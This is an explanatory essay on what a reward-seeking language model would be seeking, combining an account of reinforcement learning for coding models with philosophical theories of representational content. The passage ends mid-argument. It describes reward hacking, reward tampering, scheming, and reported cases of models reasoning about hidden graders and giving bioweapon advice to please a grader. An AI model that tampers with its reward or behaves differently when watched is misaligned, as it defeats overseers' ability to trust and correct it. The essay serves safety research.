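# What a reward-seeking model would be seeking, and whether there is a fact of the matter

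## How a model is rewarded, and what it means to say that it seeks reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning late in training. The model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming.

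Some AI researchers worry that training a model with rewards can lead it to pursue the reward itself instead of the work that the reward should measure. Such a model would do good work as long as that was the surest way to score well, but might cheat or take over the scoring if that would get it more reward. But "reward" can mean the favourable judgment of whoever or whatever marks the work, the number that records the judgment, or the change that the number causes in the model. These nearly always occur together in ordinary training, so it is hard to tell which one the model would be seeking, and it is not obvious that the question has an answer.

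### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers (the middle value when the list is sorted). The developer has eight tests. Each one calls the function on a particular list, such as one of odd length, one of even length or an empty one, and compares the result with the right answer.

The model writes a program. In training, it usually makes several separate attempts at the same task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company JetBrains trained a coding model that made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks before every adjustment to the model.

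A grader then judges each attempt. The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and for code it is often a short script. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the model's program in one file and the tests in another, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. JetBrains sent code to a similar script and free-form answers to a language model acting as judge. People may be involved in the verdict only indirectly. For one stage of training in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers also had models write the tests, and kept those with the most agreement in a majority vote.

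The software next turns the verdict into a score and stores it. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of calculating the score. If a median function passes six of the eight tests, an all-or-nothing rule gives it 0 and a pass-rate rule gives it 0.75. Both rules count only test results, so a function that returned the right answers for the eight lists in the tests and nonsense for every other list would get full marks under either. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and Li and colleagues warn that pass-rate scores can reinforce programs that merely fit the tests supplied.

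The score can also depend on more than the verdict. JetBrains reduced the scores of some correct answers that contained too many words like "wait" and "hmm", because its model had begun to think out loud where it should have been brief. A buffer stores each finished attempt with its final score until the training software collects them. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes much the same arrangement for models that carry out tasks over many steps.

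Then comes the update, a change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The size and direction of the change depend on how an attempt did relative to its siblings. In the JetBrains system,

advantage of an attempt = its own score − the average score of the other attempts at the same task.

Suppose four attempts at the median function score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful one has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The training software changes the weights to make the text of the successful program more probable and the text of the failures less probable. If all four attempts score 1, every advantage is 0 and the attempts don't change the weights.

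The software copies the new weights to the machines that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again. JetBrains repeated the cycle 500 times for one version of its model and 100 times for another. After the last cycle, the developer deploys the model, which writes median functions for customers.

The sequence that runs from the model's output, through the grader's judgment and the stored score, to the change in the weights is the reward process. Three of its links are candidates for what a model might want:

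- On the approval reading, the model wants the grader, or the people behind the grader, to judge its program favourably.
- On the stored-number reading, it wants the recorded score to be high, however it came to be high.
- On the update reading, it wants the change to its weights to reinforce what it did.

A few variations on the median task show that these are different things to want. The other attempts fail and score 0 in every row except the second.

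| What happens | Grader approves | Stored score is high | Update reinforces the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function passes all eight tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The function passes, and so does every other attempt | Yes | Yes | No |
| The function passes, but a fault turns the 1 into a 0 before the training software reads it | Yes | No | No |
| The function fails, but the model's program turns the 0 into a 1 before the training software reads it | No | Yes | Yes |
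| The function fails, and the model's program changes the 0 to a 1 only in a log that the training software never reads | No | In the log only | No |

The fourth and fifth rows are cases of reward tampering, which means altering the process that produces the reward instead of doing what that process was built to reward. They are rare in training, as are faults like the one in the third row. The second row is routine, and JetBrains discards such groups of attempts. Still, most of what shapes the model is like the first row or the opposite case, in which a failure scores low and becomes less likely. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) mostly treated the parts of the process as one thing because he expected them to be tightly correlated.

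### Where a model could get the idea of reward

A model does not normally receive its score during training. The training software uses the score to change the model's weights, but the score never appears in the text the model reads. Sam Ringer made this point in *Models Don't Get Reward* (2022). He wrote that, from the model's side, training would be like repeatedly waking with no memories, acting, and falling unconscious, with small alterations in between. He also compared training to dog breeding. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do, without ever giving them biscuits. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command.

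Ringer granted that Decision Transformers are an exception, because this type of model takes the reward as an input. Readers of his essay added that many systems train a second component to predict reward, and that this component often shares weights with the part that chooses actions. The JetBrains system also gives the model a little information about its reward. When the grader cannot score a response, the software records a zero and shows the model the error message on its next attempt. These exceptions do not amount to a model looking up its score on the median task.

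A model that thinks about reward must therefore have learned the concept somewhere else. One source is pretraining text, which includes papers, manuals and forum threads explaining how developers train language models with graders, scores and weight updates. Another is the task itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) observe that coding tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader will check, such as the tests. They show one model adding an irrelevant piece of code because a file in its workspace called grader.py checked for it. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. Cues like these indicate that there is a grader and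 what it checks, but they rarely mention weights or databases, which a model would know about mainly from pretraining.

### Three definitions of a reward-seeker

A model can score highly without seeking reward. In *Physics of RL*, Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives the extreme example of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training task and never represents reward. A less extreme model might write correct median functions because training has strengthened good programming habits, without considering the tests. From here on, a "reward-seeking model" means one that represents the reward process and whose beliefs about that process guide its actions. As Carlsmith stresses, whether training produces such models is a substantive question, and the fact that developers train with rewards does not answer it.

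Carlsmith's term is "reward-on-the-episode seeker". An episode is the set of actions that share one reward in training. For the median task, that is everything the model does between reading the request and handing in the program. (Carlsmith defines it slightly differently, as the stretch of time over which training actively pressures the model to do well.) A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands the process that assigns reward to the episode and values doing well by some part of that process for its own sake. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who aims for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. The restriction to the episode matters to him because a model that wanted as much reward as possible over all time would have reason to gather power for later, so he puts that model in a different class.

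"Some part of it" could mean many things. Carlsmith said that models seeking different parts might behave very differently in new situations, with one manipulating the people or models that do the rating and another altering numbers in a database. He also noted other distinctions, such as whether a model trained in 2023 might go on caring what the 2023 grader would have said or might care about whatever grader is in use now. Only the second kind of model has much to gain from interfering with the current grader. He called the matter "extremely messy", asked for experiments, and set it aside.

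Alex Mallen widened the category in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay of 2026. His starting point is that training selects patterns of thought that get themselves selected, and that wanting reward is only one such pattern. A fitness-seeker, in his sense, wants influence over how the deployed model behaves, or wants something that closely causes that influence. Reward on the episode is one such cause. Another is the return on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

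Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, and γ is 1, every action has a return equal to the final reward. A model that sought only the return on its current action would then write the same median function as one that sought reward over the whole episode. The two models can behave differently when rewards arrive at several points. Mallen's third case, the influence-seeker, seeks to shape the deployed model by whatever means, and would turn down a high score if accepting it made the developers less likely to keep the influence-seeker.

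Mallen also distinguishes the reward that the training software uses from the reward in the logs. A model that sought the reward used in training would overwrite it given the chance, even if the tests failed and the log still showed a low score. So the stored-number reading is incomplete unless we specify which stored number the model seeks.

Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking in a way they could measure. In their definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and adjusts its behavior to fit its beliefs about what that grader rewards. They tested for this by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, theirs treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree and applies to a model on a particular range of tasks, so a model may seek reward when it programs but not when it chats. It also differs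 from Carlsmith's by covering graders outside training, including those that score safety tests and those that monitor a model in use. Their definition distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking as well. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is hacking even if it has no beliefs about graders, and a reward-seeker may never hack if it expects honest work to be rewarded.

Of the three accounts, Mallen's goes furthest in distinguishing what a model might seek, because it separates motives by their place in the chain of causes that leads to deployment. But he warns that the boundaries are blurry and that real models are unlikely to fit the types cleanly. He also describes the reward-on-the-episode seeker only as pursuing "some notion of reward".

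### For its own sake, or as a means

An employee may want a good review because she likes good reviews or because she wants a raise. Carlsmith makes the same distinction between terminal reward-seeking, where the model values reward for its own sake, and instrumental reward-seeking, where reward serves some other aim. A terminal reward-seeker writes a good median function because it wants the function to score well, with no further aim. An instrumental one might write it because it wants to keep its present goals and believes that low scores would lead training to change them. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it seeks reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

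Both kinds of model do whatever they think will score well while a grader is watching, so Højmark and colleagues don't try to separate them. Mallen thinks there is some reason to expect the terminal kind, because a schemer has an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while it serves the plan". That reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might fade from disuse. Mallen presents this as a guess about how training affects unused reasoning.

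An instrumental reward-seeker's further aim often determines whether it seeks approval, the number or the update. For example, a model that is protecting its goals from change has to care about the update. Approval and a high number matter to it only if they affect what happens to the weights. A terminal reward-seeker has no further aim, so if there is a fact about which of the three it wants, something else has to determine it.

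### An open question, and two ways for it to be open

Meinke supervised the study by Højmark and colleagues and wrote the part that defines reward-seeking. In a discussion under *Physics of RL*, he said he was only trying to separate models that take high-scoring actions from models that think about the grading process and optimise for it. He made no claim about how a model will think about the concept of reward. He said it might think of what the grader wants (the approval reading), what will update its weights (the update reading), or the number in a particular memory location (the stored-number reading). His definition fits a model of any of these three kinds.

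A definition can reasonably leave that out if the aim is to detect reward-seeking. But this leaves open the content of the model's desire. In philosophy, the content of a mental or computational state is what the state is about, and the content of a desire is what would satisfy it. The remaining question is which rows of the table above would satisfy the model's desire.

A question like this can stay unanswered because it is underdetermined or because it is indeterminate. It is underdetermined if the evidence doesn't show which answer is true, though one of them may be. For example, Napoleon either sneezed on his tenth birthday or he didn't, but no surviving record shows which. A question is indeterminate if no fact makes one answer true and its rivals false. Whether Sherlock Holmes sneezed on his tenth birthday is indeterminate, because Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote about that day and there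 is nothing else for a historian to find.

If a reward-seeking model was trained only on cases where approval, a high score and reinforcement occurred together, its record fits all three readings. The model may be like Napoleon and have a definite representation of, say, the stored score. Someone could find that out by examining its inner workings or by testing it in a situation where the score and the approval differed. Or it may be like Holmes, with nothing in the model or its history that ties the desire to one link in the chain. Experiments could still show what such a model does when the links no longer occur together, but they would not reveal something it had wanted all along. The training record is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an account of what makes an inner state about one thing and not another.

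## The frog and the fly: how philosophers fix what a representation is about

Philosophers have tried for decades to explain what makes a representation about one thing rather than another, and much of the argument has been about a frog. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. A frog largely ignores anything that stays still, and will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

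The frog faced the inside of an aluminium bowl, and the experimenters used magnets to slide objects over the bowl's surface. One group of fibres responded best to a small dark object that entered their part of the visual field and moved in fits and starts. Changes in the lighting made no difference, and the fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object. They also did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass before the eye. They fired strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not fire when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

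Lettvin and colleagues named these fibres "convexity detectors", but said they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The first name describes what makes the fibres fire, and the second describes what the firing is good for. Philosophers have since divided over much the same distinction in explaining what a representation is about.

Philosophers usually use a simplified version of the biology, in which a cell fires when a small dark thing moves past a certain spot, and the frog's tongue darts to that spot. Most small dark moving things in the frog's habitat are flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. Does the cell's firing represent a fly, or food, or just a small dark moving thing?

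### Why a theory has to leave room for mistakes

The candidate contents imply different answers about when the frog is wrong. The cell fires in every case below, and each entry shows whether the firing is correct if it has the content named at the top of the column.

| What makes the cell fire | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Such-and-such light on the retina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
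| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small dark moth that the frog can eat | Mistake | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet on a wire | Mistake | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A fly-like pattern that an experimenter projects into the eye | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

A theory of content should identify the correct column, and that column should include some possible mistakes. A belief that today is sunny has that content partly because a rainy day would make it false. If nothing could make a state wrong, it is hard to see how it could represent one thing rather than another.

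The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, fails this test. Suppose Joan usually thinks "cat" when she sees a cat, but one day a small fox makes her think it too. We want to say that she made a mistake. But on this theory, because foxes are now among the causes of the thought, it means "cat or small fox" and Joan was right. The same reasoning would make every other apparent mistake correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor's paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) with the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem. A disjunction is an "or" statement, and the problem is to explain why a thought means "cat" and not "cat or whatever else might cause the thought".

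Looking for the strongest correlation makes things worse. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a state always correlates with a disjunction at least as well as with either half of it:

P(fly or pellet | the cell fires) ≥ P(fly | the cell fires)

If flies cause nine firings in ten and pellets cause the tenth, the probability that a given firing was caused by a fly is 0.9, and the probability that it was caused by a fly or a pellet is 1. If correlation alone determined what the firing represents, it would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog would never be wrong.

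### Functions, and what they leave open

A damaged heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Functions therefore set a standard that a thing can fail to meet, and a theory of error needs such a standard. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function, builds on this. Most of its defenders hold that an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept ancestors alive. The relevant history can be recent, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, though its distant ancestors' wings did. Many of these philosophers also hold that an individual's learning can establish functions, as natural selection does.

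An item also doesn't have to perform its function often. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so. He also considers a hypothetical case in which clouds and aeroplanes set off most of vervet monkeys' "eagle" alarm calls. The call could still mean "eagle", because looking up helps the monkeys only when an eagle is there.

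Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself that comes into being by chance. Swampman would talk and joke as Davidson did, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Because the standard theories rely on history, they imply that his parts have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. Many people find that incredible. Shea accepts this implication for simple systems and argues that without history there is nothing for content to explain. He imagines two accidental machines, one that reliably catches passing objects and one that lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If neither has a history of selection or learning, nothing makes the first machine's catches successes or the second machine's misses failures.

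Fodor's objection is more damaging to the frog's case, because he accepts the evolutionary history but denies that it settles what the cell represents. He supposes that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, are small dark moving things. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so we can describe the cell's function either way, and the content changes with the description.

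The match doesn't even need to be perfect. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, describes a creature that grabs every orange round thing it meets, most of which are peaches. He proves that its detector contributes the same amount to the creature's fitness whether we treat it as a detector of peaches or of orange round things. Invented numbers for the frog can illustrate the proof. On 100 occasions, a fly passes 45 times, a speck of dirt passes 5 times, and nothing passes the other 50. The cell fires at every fly and every speck. Each fly adds 10 units of fitness, and each wasted snap subtracts 1.

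- As a fly detector: 45 hits × 10 − 5 false alarms × 1 = 445
- As a detector of small dark moving things: 50 hits × 8.9 = 445

The 8.9 is the average value of snapping at a small dark thing, whether it is a fly or a speck. Both descriptions give the same total because the new one only moves five wasted snaps from "false alarms" to "hits". We therefore can't choose between them by looking at how useful the detector was.

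### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober had already described something else to look at in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a child's toy, a closed tube with several shelves inside. Each shelf has smaller holes than the one above it. The tube contains balls of various sizes, with a different colour for each size, and the smallest are green. If a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom.

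Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls, because the green balls get through, but selection *for* smallness, because balls get through the holes by being small. Colour makes no difference, since a small red ball would have fallen to the bottom and a large green one would have stayed at the top. This is true even if the toy never contained either.

So two properties can always occur together and still play different parts in a causal explanation. Shea cites Sober's distinction and thinks Fodor got this wrong. The things the frog's ancestors caught helped them survive because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark, even if every small dark thing in the habitat was a fly.

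The frog's case is harder than the toy's because a ball needs only one property to reach the bottom, while a fly needed two sets of properties to help a frog. It had to be small, dark and moving to make the cell fire, and it had to be nutritious to do the frog any good. Both sets belong in the explanation of why frogs have such cells. Karen Neander made the general point with an imaginary herd of antelopes in which selection favours a new form of haemoglobin. The new form takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes live on higher ground, where richer pasture makes them healthier. Selection favours the haemoglobin for all of these effects.

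For this sort of reason, Artiga denies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that Sober's distinction can solve the problem. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire at small moving targets and catches its prey about 95% of the time. If the prey is a mosquito, the dragonfly succeeds partly because the mosquito is nutritious, small enough and not poisonous. All three properties helped to cause the success, unlike the green of the balls, which had no causal role.

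### Near and far along a causal chain

"Fly", "food" and "small dark thing" all describe the same object. But the light the fly reflects and the image on the frog's retina are different things from the fly, at different points on the way from the fly to the cell. They raise a separate difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of distal content, or the distance problem for short.

To introduce the problem, Fred Dretske used the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets and live where there is little or no oxygen. According to *Magnetic Misfits*, an article from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, such bacteria normally swim towards magnetic north in the Northern Hemisphere and magnetic south in the Southern, which takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer. If someone holds a bar magnet in the right place, northern bacteria will swim up instead, into oxygen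 that kills them.

It looks like a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the magnets' function. They failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because the magnets indicated the oxygen level *by* indicating the field, and selection could not have favoured one without favouring the other. In the same way, a frog's cell can indicate a fly only by indicating a pattern of light on the retina.

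Artiga calls indeterminacy "horizontal" when the candidates for what a representation is about are different stages of a causal chain, and "vertical" when they are different properties of one object. The distinction is useful because a theory can resolve one kind but not the other.

Dretske's answer relied on learning. If an animal can go on learning new signs of the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signs for its inner state to indicate, so the distant thing is the only thing the state has indicated all along. Giving a bacterium a second sensor, say for light, would not be enough to give its inner state a distant content, because the state might then indicate "magnetic north or dim light", which is still something nearby. But some animals, and perhaps people, perceive distant objects without having learned to, and Dretske's answer would leave those perceptions without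 distant contents. He later seems to have dropped learning as a general condition on content.

He gave learning a large role in explaining how a state gets a function. In Stephen Stich's summary of the theory, a state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition F, and from then on its function is to indicate F. This learning is conditioning, in which reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did.

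Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a dilemma in this. If "indicates" means perfect correlation, so that P(F | state) = 1 throughout training, the content is fairly definite, but the learner can't have made any mistakes while learning, which is unrealistic. If "indicates" means something weaker, the learner can make mistakes, but the state will indicate many things at once. The state that makes a bird peck might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. All four correlate with the reward, and this kind of learning responds only to correlation with the reward. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state instead represents whatever the animal gets better at tracking as it notices and corrects its failed predictions. The theory wouldn't help with an animal that can't notice such failures.

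### Millikan: what the user of the signal needs

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the use of a signal and not from its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), in its 2022 revision, sets it out for the frog. A representation always stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which acts on it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. To find the content, we take three steps:

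1. We ask what function the consumer has. The tongue machinery has the function of getting food into the frog, because that is the effect that led selection to preserve it.
2. We look at the past occasions on which the consumer performed this function in the way that led selection to preserve it. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way. The capital letter marks that she means the historically important way and not the most frequent one.
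3. We ask what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions for the consumer to succeed. It had to correspond to food at the place where the tongue was going.

So the cell's firing means "frog food, there, now". A frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet or at a fly-like pattern of light. The theory handles the distance problem well because light and retinal images have never nourished frogs.

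The theory does less well with the properties of a single object. Oxygen and gravity were also necessary for past meals, but they are present whether or not the cell fires, so a defender of the theory can set them aside. Other conditions are harder to exclude. A meal helped only if the fly did not carry a disease and no crow was waiting to eat the frog. Neander objected that the content then becomes something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the producer would need the function of making signals that matched all these conditions, but that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows. Martínez argues that the indeterminacy survives this reply, and Artiga agrees that Millikan deals with the stages of the chain but not with the several useful properties of the prey.

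Papineau argues that the cell's firing means "flying insect in that direction", because the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects. The frog catches an insect in order to swallow it, swallows it in order to digest it, and so on until it leaves descendants. But these later benefits also depend on other parts of the frog, so he doesn't take the firing to mean "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer". The idea of a specific function comes from Neander. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. This helps to deliver oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, the heart has still done its own job. Likewise, the prey-catching system has done its job if it catches an insect that the throat then fails to swallow. Papineau had earlier thought the content indeterminate, because the cell could equally well belong to a larger system for filling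 the stomach. He changed his mind because we only identify the cell as a separate part when we divide the prey-catching system itself into parts.

### Neander: what the detector responds to

Neander used specific functions and reached a different conclusion. She thought a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system was selected to respond to. In her sense, a system responds to a thing when the thing causes it to do something. A frog's eye responds to size, shade and movement. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value as such, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. The firing therefore means "small dark moving thing", or something close to it.

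Her definition has a second clause to deal with distance. Let R be the sensory state, C the distant cause and P a nearer one, such as the pattern of light on the retina. R represents C and not P if

- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
- if selection also favoured producing R in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

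A frog's eye responds to light in order to respond to the small dark thing, not the other way round. This asymmetry makes the representation about the object rather than the light, but critics question whether the clause that relies on it fits the rest of her theory and whether the clause always gives sensible results.

The most common complaint about Neander's theory is that it implies a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The theory does allow for some mistakes. A frog with damage to part of its brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg, and its visual states are then wrong. But Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumed that a healthy animal's parts can't go wrong just because the surroundings are unhelpful. Shea adds that the content Neander assigns is bad at explaining failure. If a toad moves to a place full of small black specks and goes hungry,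 saying that it takes the specks for prey helps to explain what has gone wrong, while saying that it correctly detects small black things does not.

Neander's reason for her choice came from vision science. Researchers who study vision in frogs and toads explain how the animal picks out its prey by describing which visible features it registers. In mainstream theories of vision, an animal represents an object's surface features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is good to eat. If the cell represents only food, that first stage is missing.

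Neander wants content to help explain how the frog tells things apart, whereas Millikan, Papineau and Shea want it to explain why the frog's behaviour succeeds or fails. Both aims are reasonable, but it isn't obvious that one assignment of content could achieve both. Shea suggests that a more complicated visual system could represent size and movement at one stage and flies at a later one, but the frog in the simplified story has only one stage.

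### Building the content out of the candidates

Nicholas Agar proposed including all the relevant properties in the content, so that the firing means "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that, by the same reasoning, the content should also include "not poisonous" and "good for fitness", and that no scientist would attribute such a representation to an animal.

Martínez also starts from the whole list of candidates, but looks for what ties them together. Some properties occur together because an underlying mechanism keeps them together, and philosophers call such a group a homeostatic property cluster. Flies, for example, are small, dark, mobile and nutritious because of their shared biology. On Martínez's theory, the content is the cluster that explains why the useful properties and the visible ones occurred in the same objects, which for the frog gives "fly". Artiga combines this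 idea with Millikan's producers and consumers. He also concludes that the content is "fly", but his version also covers cases in which the properties occur together for some reason other than a natural kind.

These theories give one definite answer, which sounds right, but Shea doubts that they reach it for the right reason. He describes a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the plants' look and smell. Being a pitcher plant is the property that explains why these cues go together. But the frog would also spawn successfully in a pool somewhere else. The water is what matters to the frog, so the frog represents water.

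Shea's own theory begins with a task function, his term for an outcome that a system reliably achieves from different starting points and that selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to make stable. For one of the frog's cells, the outcome is catching a fly at a particular place. The content of the cell's firing is the condition whose correlation with the firing most directly explains how the frog achieves that outcome. The firing also correlates with a pattern on the retina, but that correlation explains the catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly, so the theory rules out the pattern and other stages between the fly and the cell. It also rules out "something worth eating", because the frog has other mechanisms for other kinds of prey and the broader label would hide the difference between them.

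Shea's theory doesn't narrow the content down to a single English word, because "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success equally well. He therefore says that the cell represents something "flyish". He thinks this vagueness is appropriate, because such a simple system contains nothing that could draw the distinction, and more complicated systems would have more definite contents. A few other philosophers, including Bergman, also accept some indeterminacy in what the frog's cell represents. Artiga thinks that scientists and ordinary people expect such states to have one content each, so anyone who shares his standard will count the indeterminacy against the theory. Because Shea's theory resembles Millikan's, infected flies and waiting crows may also be a problem for it. Shea replies that a causal explanation doesn't normally list everything that might have gone wrong,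 but Artiga considers this too weak to exclude properties that did contribute.

### What a desire is about

A desire is supposed to change the world, rather than match it as a perception is, so what the desire is for depends on its effects. Papineau holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect it has the function of producing, which is the effect that led some past process of selection to favour it. That process may have been natural selection among ancestors, or it may have been learning, in which case the effect rewarded the person in the past. Thirst has the function of getting water into the body, so it is a desire for water.

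Papineau uses desires in turn to explain beliefs. Suppose a woman wants food and goes to the fridge. Roughly, the belief that sends her there is true in just those conditions in which acting on it would satisfy her desire, so its content is that there is food in the fridge. (Since she also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can walk, the full account has to compare whole sets of beliefs.)

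One objection is that people can want things that nobody has wanted before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, a desire with no history of success. Other desires, such as the desire for sunny weather, can do nothing to bring about their own satisfaction. Papineau could reply that desires are made of concepts. Once ordinary desires and beliefs have given "bury", "phone" and "tree" their contents, a person can combine these concepts in new ways. This reply still needs to be worked out in detail.

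Millikan says in *A Bet With Peacocke* that something entirely new in a single organism can have a biological function, which it gets from the mechanism that made it. A chameleon on a surface that no chameleon has sat on before may turn a colour that no chameleon has ever been. That colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because that is the function of the mechanism that changes its skin. *In Defense of Proper Functions* adds that things that get their functions this way are sometimes unable to perform them, which would allow for desires that cannot be fulfilled.

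The distance problem also arises for a desire's effects. A desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and finally to greater fitness. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects. Papineau again appeals to specific functions. A thirsty man's desire has performed its own function once the water is in his body, even if his stomach is faulty and the water does him no good. This excludes the remote benefits, but critics still dispute whether it leaves exactly one effect. The answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the desire's own function.

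Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how odd the results can be. Kimu are prey to the snorf, which hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause and that the kimu enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly want to see something red. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. But selection favoured the state only because it led kimu away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents the direction that is free of snorf. Millikan accepts this, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that wanting to avoid the snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red.

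On Neander's theory, the state represents red because it responds to red. Shea agrees with Millikan as long as the kimu are very simple, and suspects that anyone who feels sure of the opposite is imagining creatures with conscious experiences of colour. Papineau thinks the answer depends on what else the state does. If its only effect is to send a kimu uphill at dawn, "free of snorf" is a natural reading. If it also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, its content would have to suit all of those uses, and "red" would be the better candidate.

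## The view that the model wants approval

A reward-seeking model gets most of its ideas about grading from human writing, where graders usually want something. Students discuss what an examiner is looking for, and employees discuss what their manager likes. The model would therefore probably think of a grader as someone to please. If thinking that way led to high scores, training would strengthen it.

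Written reasoning from real models often fits this picture. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, quotes a version of o3 from before its safety training. In one test, the model was told not to use code, and it wondered whether "they" could inspect the conversation and find out that it had used code. On an impossible coding task, it considered what hidden tests "they" might run on its work. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks with known opportunities to cheat. To satisfy a grader, the model gave advice on building bioweapons, but it seemed well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave.

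This evidence is weaker than it looks. Qi and colleagues report that their model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader *or* to get a high score, which are different desires. The o3 version used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably and, as training went on, increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was monitoring or grading it. Of those last two words, only "watchers" suggests something that could approve of the model. A model that wanted only a high score would also consider what the grader wants, just as an employee who only wants a raise pays attention to what her manager likes. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action cleanly.

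### Millikan's theory and the median function

The history of training gives the approval reading a better argument. On Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on what its user needs.

Suppose that a model has drafted a median function, and that some inner signal then indicates whether the draft will do. If the signal is positive, the model hands the draft in, and otherwise it rewrites it. The producer of the signal is whatever part of the model reads the request, the tests and the draft. The consumer is the part that hands the draft in or starts again. Millikan's three steps then go as follows:

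1. The consumer's function is the effect that led training to preserve it. It got drafts past the grader, and the training software reinforced it when it did.
2. On the occasions when this worked, the model handed in a draft, the script ran the eight tests, the draft passed them all, the software stored a 1, and the update made the same behaviour more likely.
3. For the consumer to succeed on those occasions, the signal had to correspond to a draft that the grader would pass. If the signal was positive and the draft failed two tests, an all-or-nothing rule gave it 0 and the update discouraged what the model had done.

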